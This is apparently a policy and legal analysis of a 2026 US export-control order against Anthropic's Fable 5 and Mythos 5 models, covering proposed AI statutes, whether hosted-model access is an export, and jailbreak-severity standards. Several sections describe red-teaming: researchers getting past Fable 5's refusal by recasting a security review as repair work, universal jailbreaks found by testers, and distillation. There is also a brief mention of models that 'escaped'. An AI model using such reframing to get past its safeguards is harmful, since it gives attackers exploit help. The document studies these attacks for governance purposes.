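Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date quickly. The July bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, dangerous models can fall below that threshold, but the bill lets the regulator raise the threshold and not lower it. The EU's law is more flexible, because the Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction and designate individual models below it. A test based on deaths or damage should last longer, although officials then have to predict the harm.

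### Large firms and emergencies

If only rich companies can afford to follow a rule, it protects them from competition. When Amodei made his proposal, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The charge is most plausible against a system of prior approval, because an established company can keep selling its existing models while it waits for a decision, but a newcomer waiting for approval of its only model has nothing to sell.

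The July FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by increasing duties with company size. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verifier for continuous assessment. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, though the Secretary could issue an emergency order against any company whose model crossed the computing threshold. An emergency power alone puts little burden on a newcomer until officials use it.

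Most of the proposals include such a power. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another proposal in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The EU's rules also let officials act before a hearing when they have to. People who want a statute therefore mostly agree with Sacks that the government may sometimes need to act immediately. Unlike him, they would require officials to give reasons and show their evidence in the following weeks, and to let the order expire if they could not support it.

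### The June order under each system

The EU's enforcement powers did not exist in June. If they had, the Commission could have asked Anthropic for information and demanded access to Fable 5 on Friday 12 June, but it would have needed to invoke urgency to restrict the model that day. An ordinary hearing period of ten working days would have ended on 26 June, when the US government was already letting Mythos 5 return. A restriction would also have applied to the European market rather than to people of particular nationalities. Anthropic could have complied by blocking access in European countries, while Americans and its own foreign engineers in California kept using the model.

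Lutnick could still have shut down Fable 5 on 12 June under the July FRONTIER Act, assuming the model took enough computing power to be covered. He would have had to claim that a catastrophe was present or impending, and Anthropic's main defence, that other public models could find the same flaws, would have been central to the legal test. He could also have suspended access only until Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique. Congress would have received a copy of the order and its basis by 15 June, three days before four House members wrote asking him for his criteria.

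A statutory process would have given Anthropic reasons, evidence and a deadline, but the shutdown could have lasted longer than it did. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on Monday 15 June, Lutnick could have taken until 15 July to decide, and the provisional order could have stayed in force for another week, whereas the actual controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic could have applied to have the order lifted once its new classifier was ready, but Lutnick would have had 14 days to answer.

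Under MONITOR, the government would have decided whether to allow Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June. Officials did not object when Anthropic told them the model was coming, so they might well have approved it. Amazon would then have found the bypass in a model the government had cleared, and officials would have had to explain why they were reversing their own decision. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model inside Anthropic first. They might have found the bypass, though Anthropic's own testers had apparently missed it. In that law's first 18 months, before the evaluators started work, the Commerce Secretary could have done little except use the emergency power.

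California and New York could not have stopped the release. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to prepare a court petition that Friday afternoon, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale until a judge ruled. Customers would probably never have lost the model if the bypass was as minor as Moussouris thought. But if Sacks was right about the cyber weapon, attackers could have kept using it while the court considered the harm to Anthropic.

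## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The Commerce Department could not use any of these statutes in June, so it relied on export law. Its order therefore bound Anthropic's customers only if using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was an export. The department withdrew the controls before any court ruled on that question, so a company that received the same letter now would face the same uncertainty.

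### The letter and its two legal bases

Lutnick's letter, as quoted by News Times, required a licence "prior to the export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models. A re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or purpose within one foreign country. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered both of these, as well as sending or taking a model out of the United States and releasing one to a foreign person inside the country. All of these involve handing over a model, and it isn't obvious that a customer who types a question and reads the answer receives one.

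After Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. A day earlier, Rozenshtein, who did not have the text, had found the government's legal authority plausible, but he also doubted that remote use of a model is an export.

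Lutnick cited one regulation and one statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It lets him use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes the June letter well.

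But the Secretary can use this power only on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The public must also have a chance to comment. The department does not appear to have published any such finding on frontier models. Kessler, the head of BIS, claimed that the law required no interagency review, which seems inconsistent with this statute.

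A worldwide requirement fits the statute poorly in other ways. In choosing how strict to be, the Secretary must consider which countries already face US restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. He need not require a licence when a company sells a finished item that it generally offers to customers. He may still require one, but ordinary product sales were evidently not Congress's main concern.

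*§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, concerns military intelligence in countries including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will be used for military intelligence or reach an agency such as Russia's GRU.

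Critics find this a strange basis for a ban on all foreign nationals, since the ban also covers Japanese banks and French students with no ties to Russian military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The regulation defines such a use quite narrowly, as work on weapons and other listed military items in support of an intelligence agency. "Is informed" letters also tend to name particular customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, whereas this one applied worldwide.

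The government could reasonably answer part of this argument. The regulation covers military-intelligence users as well as uses, so the government would not have to show that the GRU wanted Fable 5 for a listed weapon. The regulation also covers diversion, which can start in a friendly country. A GRU officer could have opened an account in Paris under a false name, and Anthropic would have had trouble noticing. That could justify controls on more countries than the regulation lists. But controls on foreign users would not stop the same officer from borrowing an American's account, and it is a stretch to describe every export to every foreign person as "specific exports".

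The choice of regulation also made the offered licence harder to get than it seemed. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so a London hospital that applied to regain access to Fable 5 would probably have been refused.

The statute covers exports and transfers of technology, and the regulation covers exports and transfers of any item within BIS's jurisdiction. Neither makes using a hosted model an export, so whether either applied to Anthropic's customers depends on how BIS defines an export.

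### What could count as the export

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, two kinds of export matter for AI. One is shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States. The other, called a deemed export, is releasing technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person inside the country. A release happens when an inspection by the foreign person, or an oral or written exchange with them, reveals the technology or source code.

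With a hosted model, the export could be the weights, the model's answers or access to the running model. Who needs a licence depends on which of these counts as the export.

| If the export is | Customers abroad | Foreign customers in the United States | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if they handle the weights |
| The model's answers | Covered if an answer contains controlled technology | Covered if an answer contains controlled technology | Covered if an answer contains controlled technology |
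| Access to the running model | All covered | All covered | All covered |

### The weights

Rozenshtein thinks export rules apply most clearly to a model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. If Anthropic copied Fable 5's weights to a data centre in Frankfurt, it would be sending an item out of the country. If it gave the files to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, it would probably be making a deemed export.

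The engineer's access may not count as a deemed export, because the definition excludes *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. Model weights are billions of numbers, about as unreadable as object code. But BIS classed weights as technology when it added them to its control list in January 2025, so a court would at least know the agency's position.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) describes a BIS opinion that cloud companies need no deemed-export licence for the foreign administrators who maintain their systems. Amazon might likewise not need a licence for a foreign engineer who maintains the servers holding Fable 5's weights.

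An order covering only model weights would have affected almost nobody except some of Anthropic's own researchers, so the company could have kept selling access to Fable 5 worldwide.

### The model's answers

Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein points out that some of a model's answers arguably fit this definition. Suppose a user in Paris asks Fable 5 for a working attack on a power company's network. If the answer contains information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools, Anthropic has sent technology abroad. If the user is instead a French engineer in Seattle, the same answer is a deemed export because it is a written exchange that reveals technology to a foreign person.

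In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security found that a foreign customer who uses a program in the cloud receives no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology". That leaves room to argue that using a hosted model can count as an export.

The argument covers very few answers, though. The export regulations don't apply to information outside their definition of technology, such as a recipe or a tax letter. They also don't apply to published information, which would exclude an answer that only repeats a public security notice. Lutnick named two models but didn't mention their answers or any controlled items that those answers might help someone build.

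Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the model from giving dangerous, controlled answers. The department could have argued this in June, since Amazon had just bypassed those safeguards. But on this theory, Anthropic should have been able to comply by repairing them. A requirement limited to certain answers would have let Anthropic try to repair them while harmless uses continued.

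### Access to the running model

Only the broadest theory, that access itself is an export, covers everyone Anthropic cut off. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on transfers of technology to the "mere usage" of a model. The department seems to have treated access as an export throughout. Axios reported that when it cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations on 26 June, the department still wrote of a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" the model, although those organisations used it over the internet.

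BIS's own past positions are the main obstacle to treating the use of a hosted model as an export. In 2008 a company asked whether renting out computing power over the internet was subject to export rules. BIS replied in January 2009 that the service was not, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have needed to know in 2026.

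The 2014 opinion covers a situation closer to a hosted model. It concerned online stores where customers use a program's features without downloading it. They send data to a US server, which processes it and returns the results. BIS concluded that no software leaves the country, and that it therefore had no basis for requiring a licence, even when the users were foreign governments.

For foreign customers inside the United States, the government also has to show that a release occurred. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The test is whether the person learns the technology or sees the source code. A Fable 5 subscriber sees neither the weights nor the code that runs them, although the phrase does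 not fit perfectly because the subscriber has real access to the model's abilities.

These positions do not bind the government as firmly as a court ruling would. BIS limited its 2009 opinion to the facts it was given and warned that different facts could create different obligations. The opinion concerned a service whose customers ran their own programs, and the provider couldn't see what they were running. Anthropic's model writes the answers and its classifiers check them, so it is easier to argue that Anthropic sends something to its users than that a company renting out processors does.

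The government could also try to apply a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted in December 2024 to hosted models. Under the rule, set out in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a software key that lets someone use a program needs the same authorisation as the program itself. The government could argue that this includes API keys, the codes that identify a customer's requests, because they also let someone use a program. But BIS appears to have written the rule for licence keys to software that the customer receives. If the rule covered every login to a hosted service, BIS would have overturned its cloud opinions without saying so.

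A more serious reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, the government can argue that access gradually hands over the technology. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group would do this with Mythos.

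The Harvard essay answers by pointing to how export rules treat object code. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison does not help with users abroad, because sending them object code is an export, but those users receive neither the model's object code nor its weights.

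Distillation also takes a large number of responses, so the risk of it might justify requiring a licence for customers who send millions of requests, or capping what any one account can collect. That risk does little to explain why a Canadian student needed a licence to ask one question. The claim that all access is an export looks weak under the current regulations. The government could better defend an order covering the weights or particular dangerous answers, but neither order would have required a worldwide shutdown.

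BIS can restrict services without calling them exports. In the 2009 opinion, it warned that a cloud provider needs a licence before it knowingly helps certain missile or chemical weapons projects. The current regulations extend similar limits to some military-intelligence uses and users. Lutnick could have relied on these limits to stop Anthropic from serving a foreign intelligence agency. But they would have applied only if the company knew, or was aware of a high probability, that it was serving such a customer, so they would not have covered foreign users in general.

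### The exception for published software

Anthropic had another possible defence, at least for Fable 5. Under the export regulations, technology or software falls outside BIS's control once a company has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through a subscription that anyone can buy. The Harvard essay considers this defence plausible.

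The exception for published material works best against the government's broadest claim, that letting the public use Fable 5 transfers the model to them. On that view, selling subscriptions to the public looks rather like publishing the model. The exception isn't needed if use transfers nothing, because then there was no export.

The government could answer that Anthropic never offered Fable 5 without restrictions, since it blocked some countries and kept the weights secret. That answer is probably right about the model itself, because subscribers could not copy it or pass it on. The exception cannot apply to Mythos 5, because only chosen organisations could use it.

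The exclusion for published material fits a model with downloadable weights much better than a hosted one. Once a company posts the weights for anyone to download, they would ordinarily count as published and fall outside export control. The law therefore gives the government the least control over this stage of release, which is the only one a company cannot reverse.

### Sanctions and free speech

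The Treasury Department's sanctions office can restrict services as well as goods, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* notes that a US cloud company can violate sanctions by providing a service to a user in Iran, even if BIS doesn't consider the service an export of software. Anthropic has to obey sanctions whatever a court decides about exports.

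However, sanctions would have been an awkward basis for the June order. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president act in a declared emergency. The Harvard essay considers an existing emergency order on information technology, but that order was designed for imports and requires officials to decide which countries or persons are foreign adversaries. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

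The emergency act also contains the Berman Amendment, which stops the government from using the act to block "informational materials". Congress wrote this protection for materials such as books and films, and no court has settled whether it covers a model or its answers. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that the protection applies.

The Harvard essay treats the amendment as a limit that export law lacks. But section 4817, which Lutnick cited, bars the Secretary from controlling technology described in the part of the emergency act that contains the amendment. If a court accepted that Fable 5 or its answers were informational materials, Lutnick would lose one of his two legal bases, leaving only the regulation about military intelligence.

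The free-speech argument is related but broader. Both the exception for published software and the Berman Amendment reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information. A challenger could argue that the order stopped an American company from sending foreign readers any answer without permission, even a harmless essay. The government would reply that it was controlling a tool, not a message. Hoefer thinks the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code. That supports controls on the model's weights, but a ban on every answer is much harder to defend than a ban on instructions for attacking a computer.

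### The weights rule that Commerce stopped enforcing

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a public rule on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

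The rule remained legally in effect, although many accounts say that it ended there. The law firm Pillsbury explains that GAO accepted Commerce's position that the rescission was only planned, because the department had not taken the formal steps to repeal the rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026, but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS withdrew it in March. A provision on model weights made abroad was still in the regulations in April.

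Lutnick could hardly have used this rule against Anthropic, since his department had told companies that it would not enforce the rule. The rule also would not have covered ordinary customers. The National Law Review explains that it also addressed Chinese companies that rent US computing power to develop AI. BIS would presume that some of these rentals led to an unauthorised export of a controlled model. The export in those cases was the model itself, which the Chinese customer would end up with. BIS would have had little need for that presumption if it had thought that using a model remotely was already an export.

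### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted to close the gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, 369 to 22 (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). The sponsor, Rep. Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, 2026).

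The debate was mostly about chips. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in an overseas data centre. Rep. Bill Huizenga argued that a customer who is barred from buying a chip should be barred from renting one too.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is worded broadly enough to cover hosted models too. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Secretary must also determine that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Fable 5's weights on a server in Virginia could be such an item, and a Canadian student in Boston would be using them from a different location. The definition covers any foreign person, although one supporter described the bill as aimed at users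 from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The bill would add remote access to export law as a separate activity that Commerce can regulate, rather than just broaden the word "export". This suggests that the House thought the existing words did not cover remote access. That helps Anthropic's side somewhat, but one chamber's opinion in 2026 does not determine what Congress meant in 2018. Another supporter, Rep. Gabe Amo, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. The government could argue that the bill would clarify a power it already has.

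The Senate has not passed the House bill. In December 2025, Sen. David McCormick introduced a companion bill, which went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the House bill in the same committee in August. Like the other pending bills, the House bill will expire in early January unless the Senate acts.

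### Twelve questions for Lutnick

House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the department's legal position in a letter dated 18 June. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, contains twelve questions. The members asked Lutnick to identify every law he relied on and to explain how he had found a risk of military-intelligence use. They also asked whether he had followed the process that section 4817 requires and, if not, why he thought he could skip it.

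They asked whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters and, if the department meant to apply the control generally, when it would write a public rule. They did not directly ask whether using a hosted model is an export, although a full answer about the legal basis would have had to address that.

The members offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary and asked for a reply by 26 June. Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations that day. He does not appear to have answered the questions publicly, although Kessler's remark about interagency review addressed one of them.

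### China's draft controls

China has proposed a clearer rule. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model in a data centre in Singapore, but not to serve customers there from servers in China.

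If the United States had made the same distinction in June, the order would have controlled where Anthropic's weights could go without affecting its foreign customers. China's choice is partly commercial, since its AI companies want users abroad, and the ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. But the distinction gives China little protection against distillation or misuse by foreign customers, the dangers an American official would probably mention first.

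The draft is stricter than US law on open-source models. US law generally doesn't restrict published software. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, but other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

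### What a company can rely on now

An American company that has not received a letter can generally let foreign customers use its hosted models without an export licence. It still has to obey sanctions and must not knowingly help the weapons projects and intelligence agencies that the regulations name. It should be more careful with the weights, and know where every copy is and which foreign employees can open the files. The government could issue an order limited to weights just as suddenly, and that order would be easier to defend in court.

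A company that receives a letter should assume it covers all use of the model until the department agrees otherwise, because the penalties make it dangerous to act on even a good legal argument. But the company can immediately ask in writing whether the department means the weights, certain answers or every use. If officials chose either of the narrower readings, the company could restore access for most customers without waiting for a lawsuit.

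A court could settle the dispute by deciding whether sending a prompt to a hosted model and receiving its answer counts as an export or release of the model, but it might rule on other grounds. A judge could throw out an order like the June one because it went beyond military intelligence in the listed countries, or because the department had skipped the steps in section 4817. Either ruling would help the company but leave the meaning of "export" undecided. In Legion's case, the government can also argue that there is nothing left to decide because the controls are no longer in place.

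BIS could write a public rule that treats the use of some hosted models as an export. Its current regulations don't define the limits of its legal authority, so the old cloud opinions would not prevent such a rule. Companies could then challenge the rule as going beyond the 2018 statute.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about whether using a hosted model counts as an export by giving Commerce power over remote access. It would not specify how dangerous a model must be before the Secretary of Commerce can act. The Secretary would only have to determine that its use "could pose a serious risk", and Secretary Lutnick would surely have said that about Fable 5.

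## How much danger should justify a withdrawal

Most of the public evidence about how dangerous Fable 5 was comes from people who have read Amazon's report. They largely agree on what the model did, but whether that justified withdrawing it depends a good deal on what one compares it with.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped once the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs.

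Anthropic later added that the model had identified several vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. This code may be the kind of output Moussouris calls a test script. A good way to check a patch is to try the attack it should stop, and a script that does this may also work as an attack on an unpatched system. That could explain why the same report led Sacks to speak of a cyber weapon and Moussouris to deny that this was a bypass.

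The experiment shows that a simple change of request got past Fable 5's safeguards, but it provides much less evidence of how dangerous the model then became. Researchers can check a model's answers when they use known or planted flaws. However, the known flaws may have been in the model's training data, and planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that professionals have overlooked for years. Officials had more reason to fear a model that could find those overlooked flaws.

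Moussouris is reasonably independent. She says in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison that Anthropic was not paying her, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But she was reviewing a paper, and she doesn't describe running any tests of her own. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Someone could accept her account of the experiment and still weigh that value and risk differently.

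Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The letter shows how much defenders valued the model, but it adds no evidence about the bypass.

### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic tried the report's tasks on other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model from 2025. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed "any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities".

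This comparison is good evidence that an attacker gained little from the particular answers in Amazon's report. It would be stronger if someone other than Anthropic had run it, or if Anthropic had given success rates. Without those rates, a model that finds a flaw on the first attempt and a less useful one that finds it on the fiftieth are both counted as models that "could" find it.

The comparison also covers only the behaviour that Amazon reported. Two models can both complete an easy task even if one is more capable. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the same technique might have revealed flaws in harder code that GPT-5.5 would miss. Amazon's tasks, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe them, could not rule this out.

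In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic considers it low-risk to find vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, and allows many such requests. It aims to block exploit development and "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. By this list, most of what Amazon got out of the model was low-risk, but it looks like the classifiers should have stopped the exploit demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless described the technique as giving access only to routine defensive work. An exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write is probably not very dangerous, but the safeguard still partly failed.

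### Whether any bypass should be enough

One possible standard is that a company must withdraw a powerful model if someone can get past its safeguards. This has some logic, because Fable 5 was fit for general release only because of its safeguards, and a way past them undermines the reason for releasing it. Officials can also apply the standard quickly, because they only need to see the bypass work. The demand that Anthropic fix the model or withdraw it came close to this standard.

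If any successful jailbreak justified withdrawal, every model would have to be withdrawn. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why. A model or classifier learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better examples reduce its mistakes, but some will always remain, and an attacker can search for them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, developed a search method that needs no access to the model's inner workings.

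In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also took only hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it evidently did not count AISI's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that someone has since found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

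Anthropic knew of successful jailbreaks before it launched Fable 5. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults, drew about 100,000 attempts. These produced two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks, but no universal one. Under a strict version of the standard, Anthropic could not have released Fable 5 at all, and OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-5.5. Anthropic was therefore right that such a standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

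Officials may have intended a narrower standard, since one of them said that models below Mythos's level did not need clearance. That standard would exempt weaker models but still stop every release at the frontier, which is what the dispute is about.

A more workable version would measure how much effort a bypass takes. CNAS reports that in January an Anthropic defence withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. A regulator could require a model to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, and some models would pass. Fable 5 might have passed on universal jailbreaks and failed on narrow ones, so the regulator would still have to decide how much narrow jailbreaks matter.

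### What the bypass adds to existing tools

Under the other standard, the danger is judged by what the bypass lets an attacker do that they could not do already. If GPT-5.5 will find the same software flaw without a bypass, switching off Fable 5 does not protect the software's owner. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applies a similar test to a model's help with weapons.

In cybersecurity, the same skill can serve attackers and defenders. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, points out that finding a vulnerability helps an attacker exploit it and a defender patch it. If officials count only the attacker's use of a skill, they will find a reason to withdraw almost any capable programming model.

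But the standard allows risk to build up. Suppose a government permits any model that is at most 10% more useful to attackers than the best one already on sale. Each new model becomes the baseline for the next, so if every release reaches the limit, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as useful to attackers as the original (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6).

Something like this may have happened in 2026. Weeks after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable, with its own safeguards. By June, Anthropic was citing GPT-5.5 as evidence that the abilities in Amazon's report were already widely available. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, whose underlying model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Less than three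 months earlier, Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get Fable 5 to do roughly the same thing.

That doesn't prove the world had become more dangerous. Defenders use the same models, and once they fix a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it on updated systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an ability considered advanced today may become common defensive practice. But comparing a model with its latest rival can't show whether defenders are keeping up, because it ignores how far the whole field has advanced.

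A government could correct for this by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year, and deciding whether to tolerate the total increase in danger since then. If the increase were too high, the fair response would be a rule for all models of that strength, because attackers could switch to the nearest rivals if only the newest model were withdrawn. Asking what the bypass adds is therefore the better of the two standards for a decision about a single model.

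### The new classifier and its costs

Anthropic says that its new classifier, trained in cooperation with the government, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But an attacker can try more than once. If the block rate were exactly 99% and attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts should also be easier to detect through monitoring.

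The figure is Anthropic's own measurement and covers only one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a variation that Amazon never tried. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, did broader testing. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

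CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic has reported CAISI's view correctly, the department's own testers thought highly of the same safeguards that had prompted the department's order. Both judgements could be right, since a safeguard can be stronger than any rival's and still have a simple flaw. But the disagreement suggests Lutnick either acted before he had his testers' opinion or gave it little weight.

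The repair made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it has not said how many more. Those requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are what defenders do every day. She adds that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. In June, she had predicted that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

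Her prediction was largely right about the first repair, but the drawback was not permanent. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, even though the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable. The safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The improvement may come partly from better classifiers and partly from Anthropic's decision to stop blocking something it had come to see as acceptable.

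### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June the industry still had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Within days of Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Reviewers use it to score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
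|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to get from the jailbreak to an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
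| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Reviewers add up the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

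Two rules modify the sum. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it because the company has no quick fix, for example, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

Anthropic's ratings are easy to accept at the extremes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rates that prompt CJS-4 and rates a simple database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, CJS-0.

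One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. Capability gain would be well above zero, so scoring would continue. Breadth would be zero if the technique found only this flaw, and higher if it found others. Ease of weaponisation would depend on how much prompting the attacker still had to do, and discoverability on whether the finder had kept the technique secret. The total would give a provisional level. Reviewers could then raise it, because Anthropic's stated reasons for doing so include a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely deployed software.

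The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops at the first step. The score differs even though the model does the same thing in both cases, so the scale builds in the second standard, along with its moving baseline.

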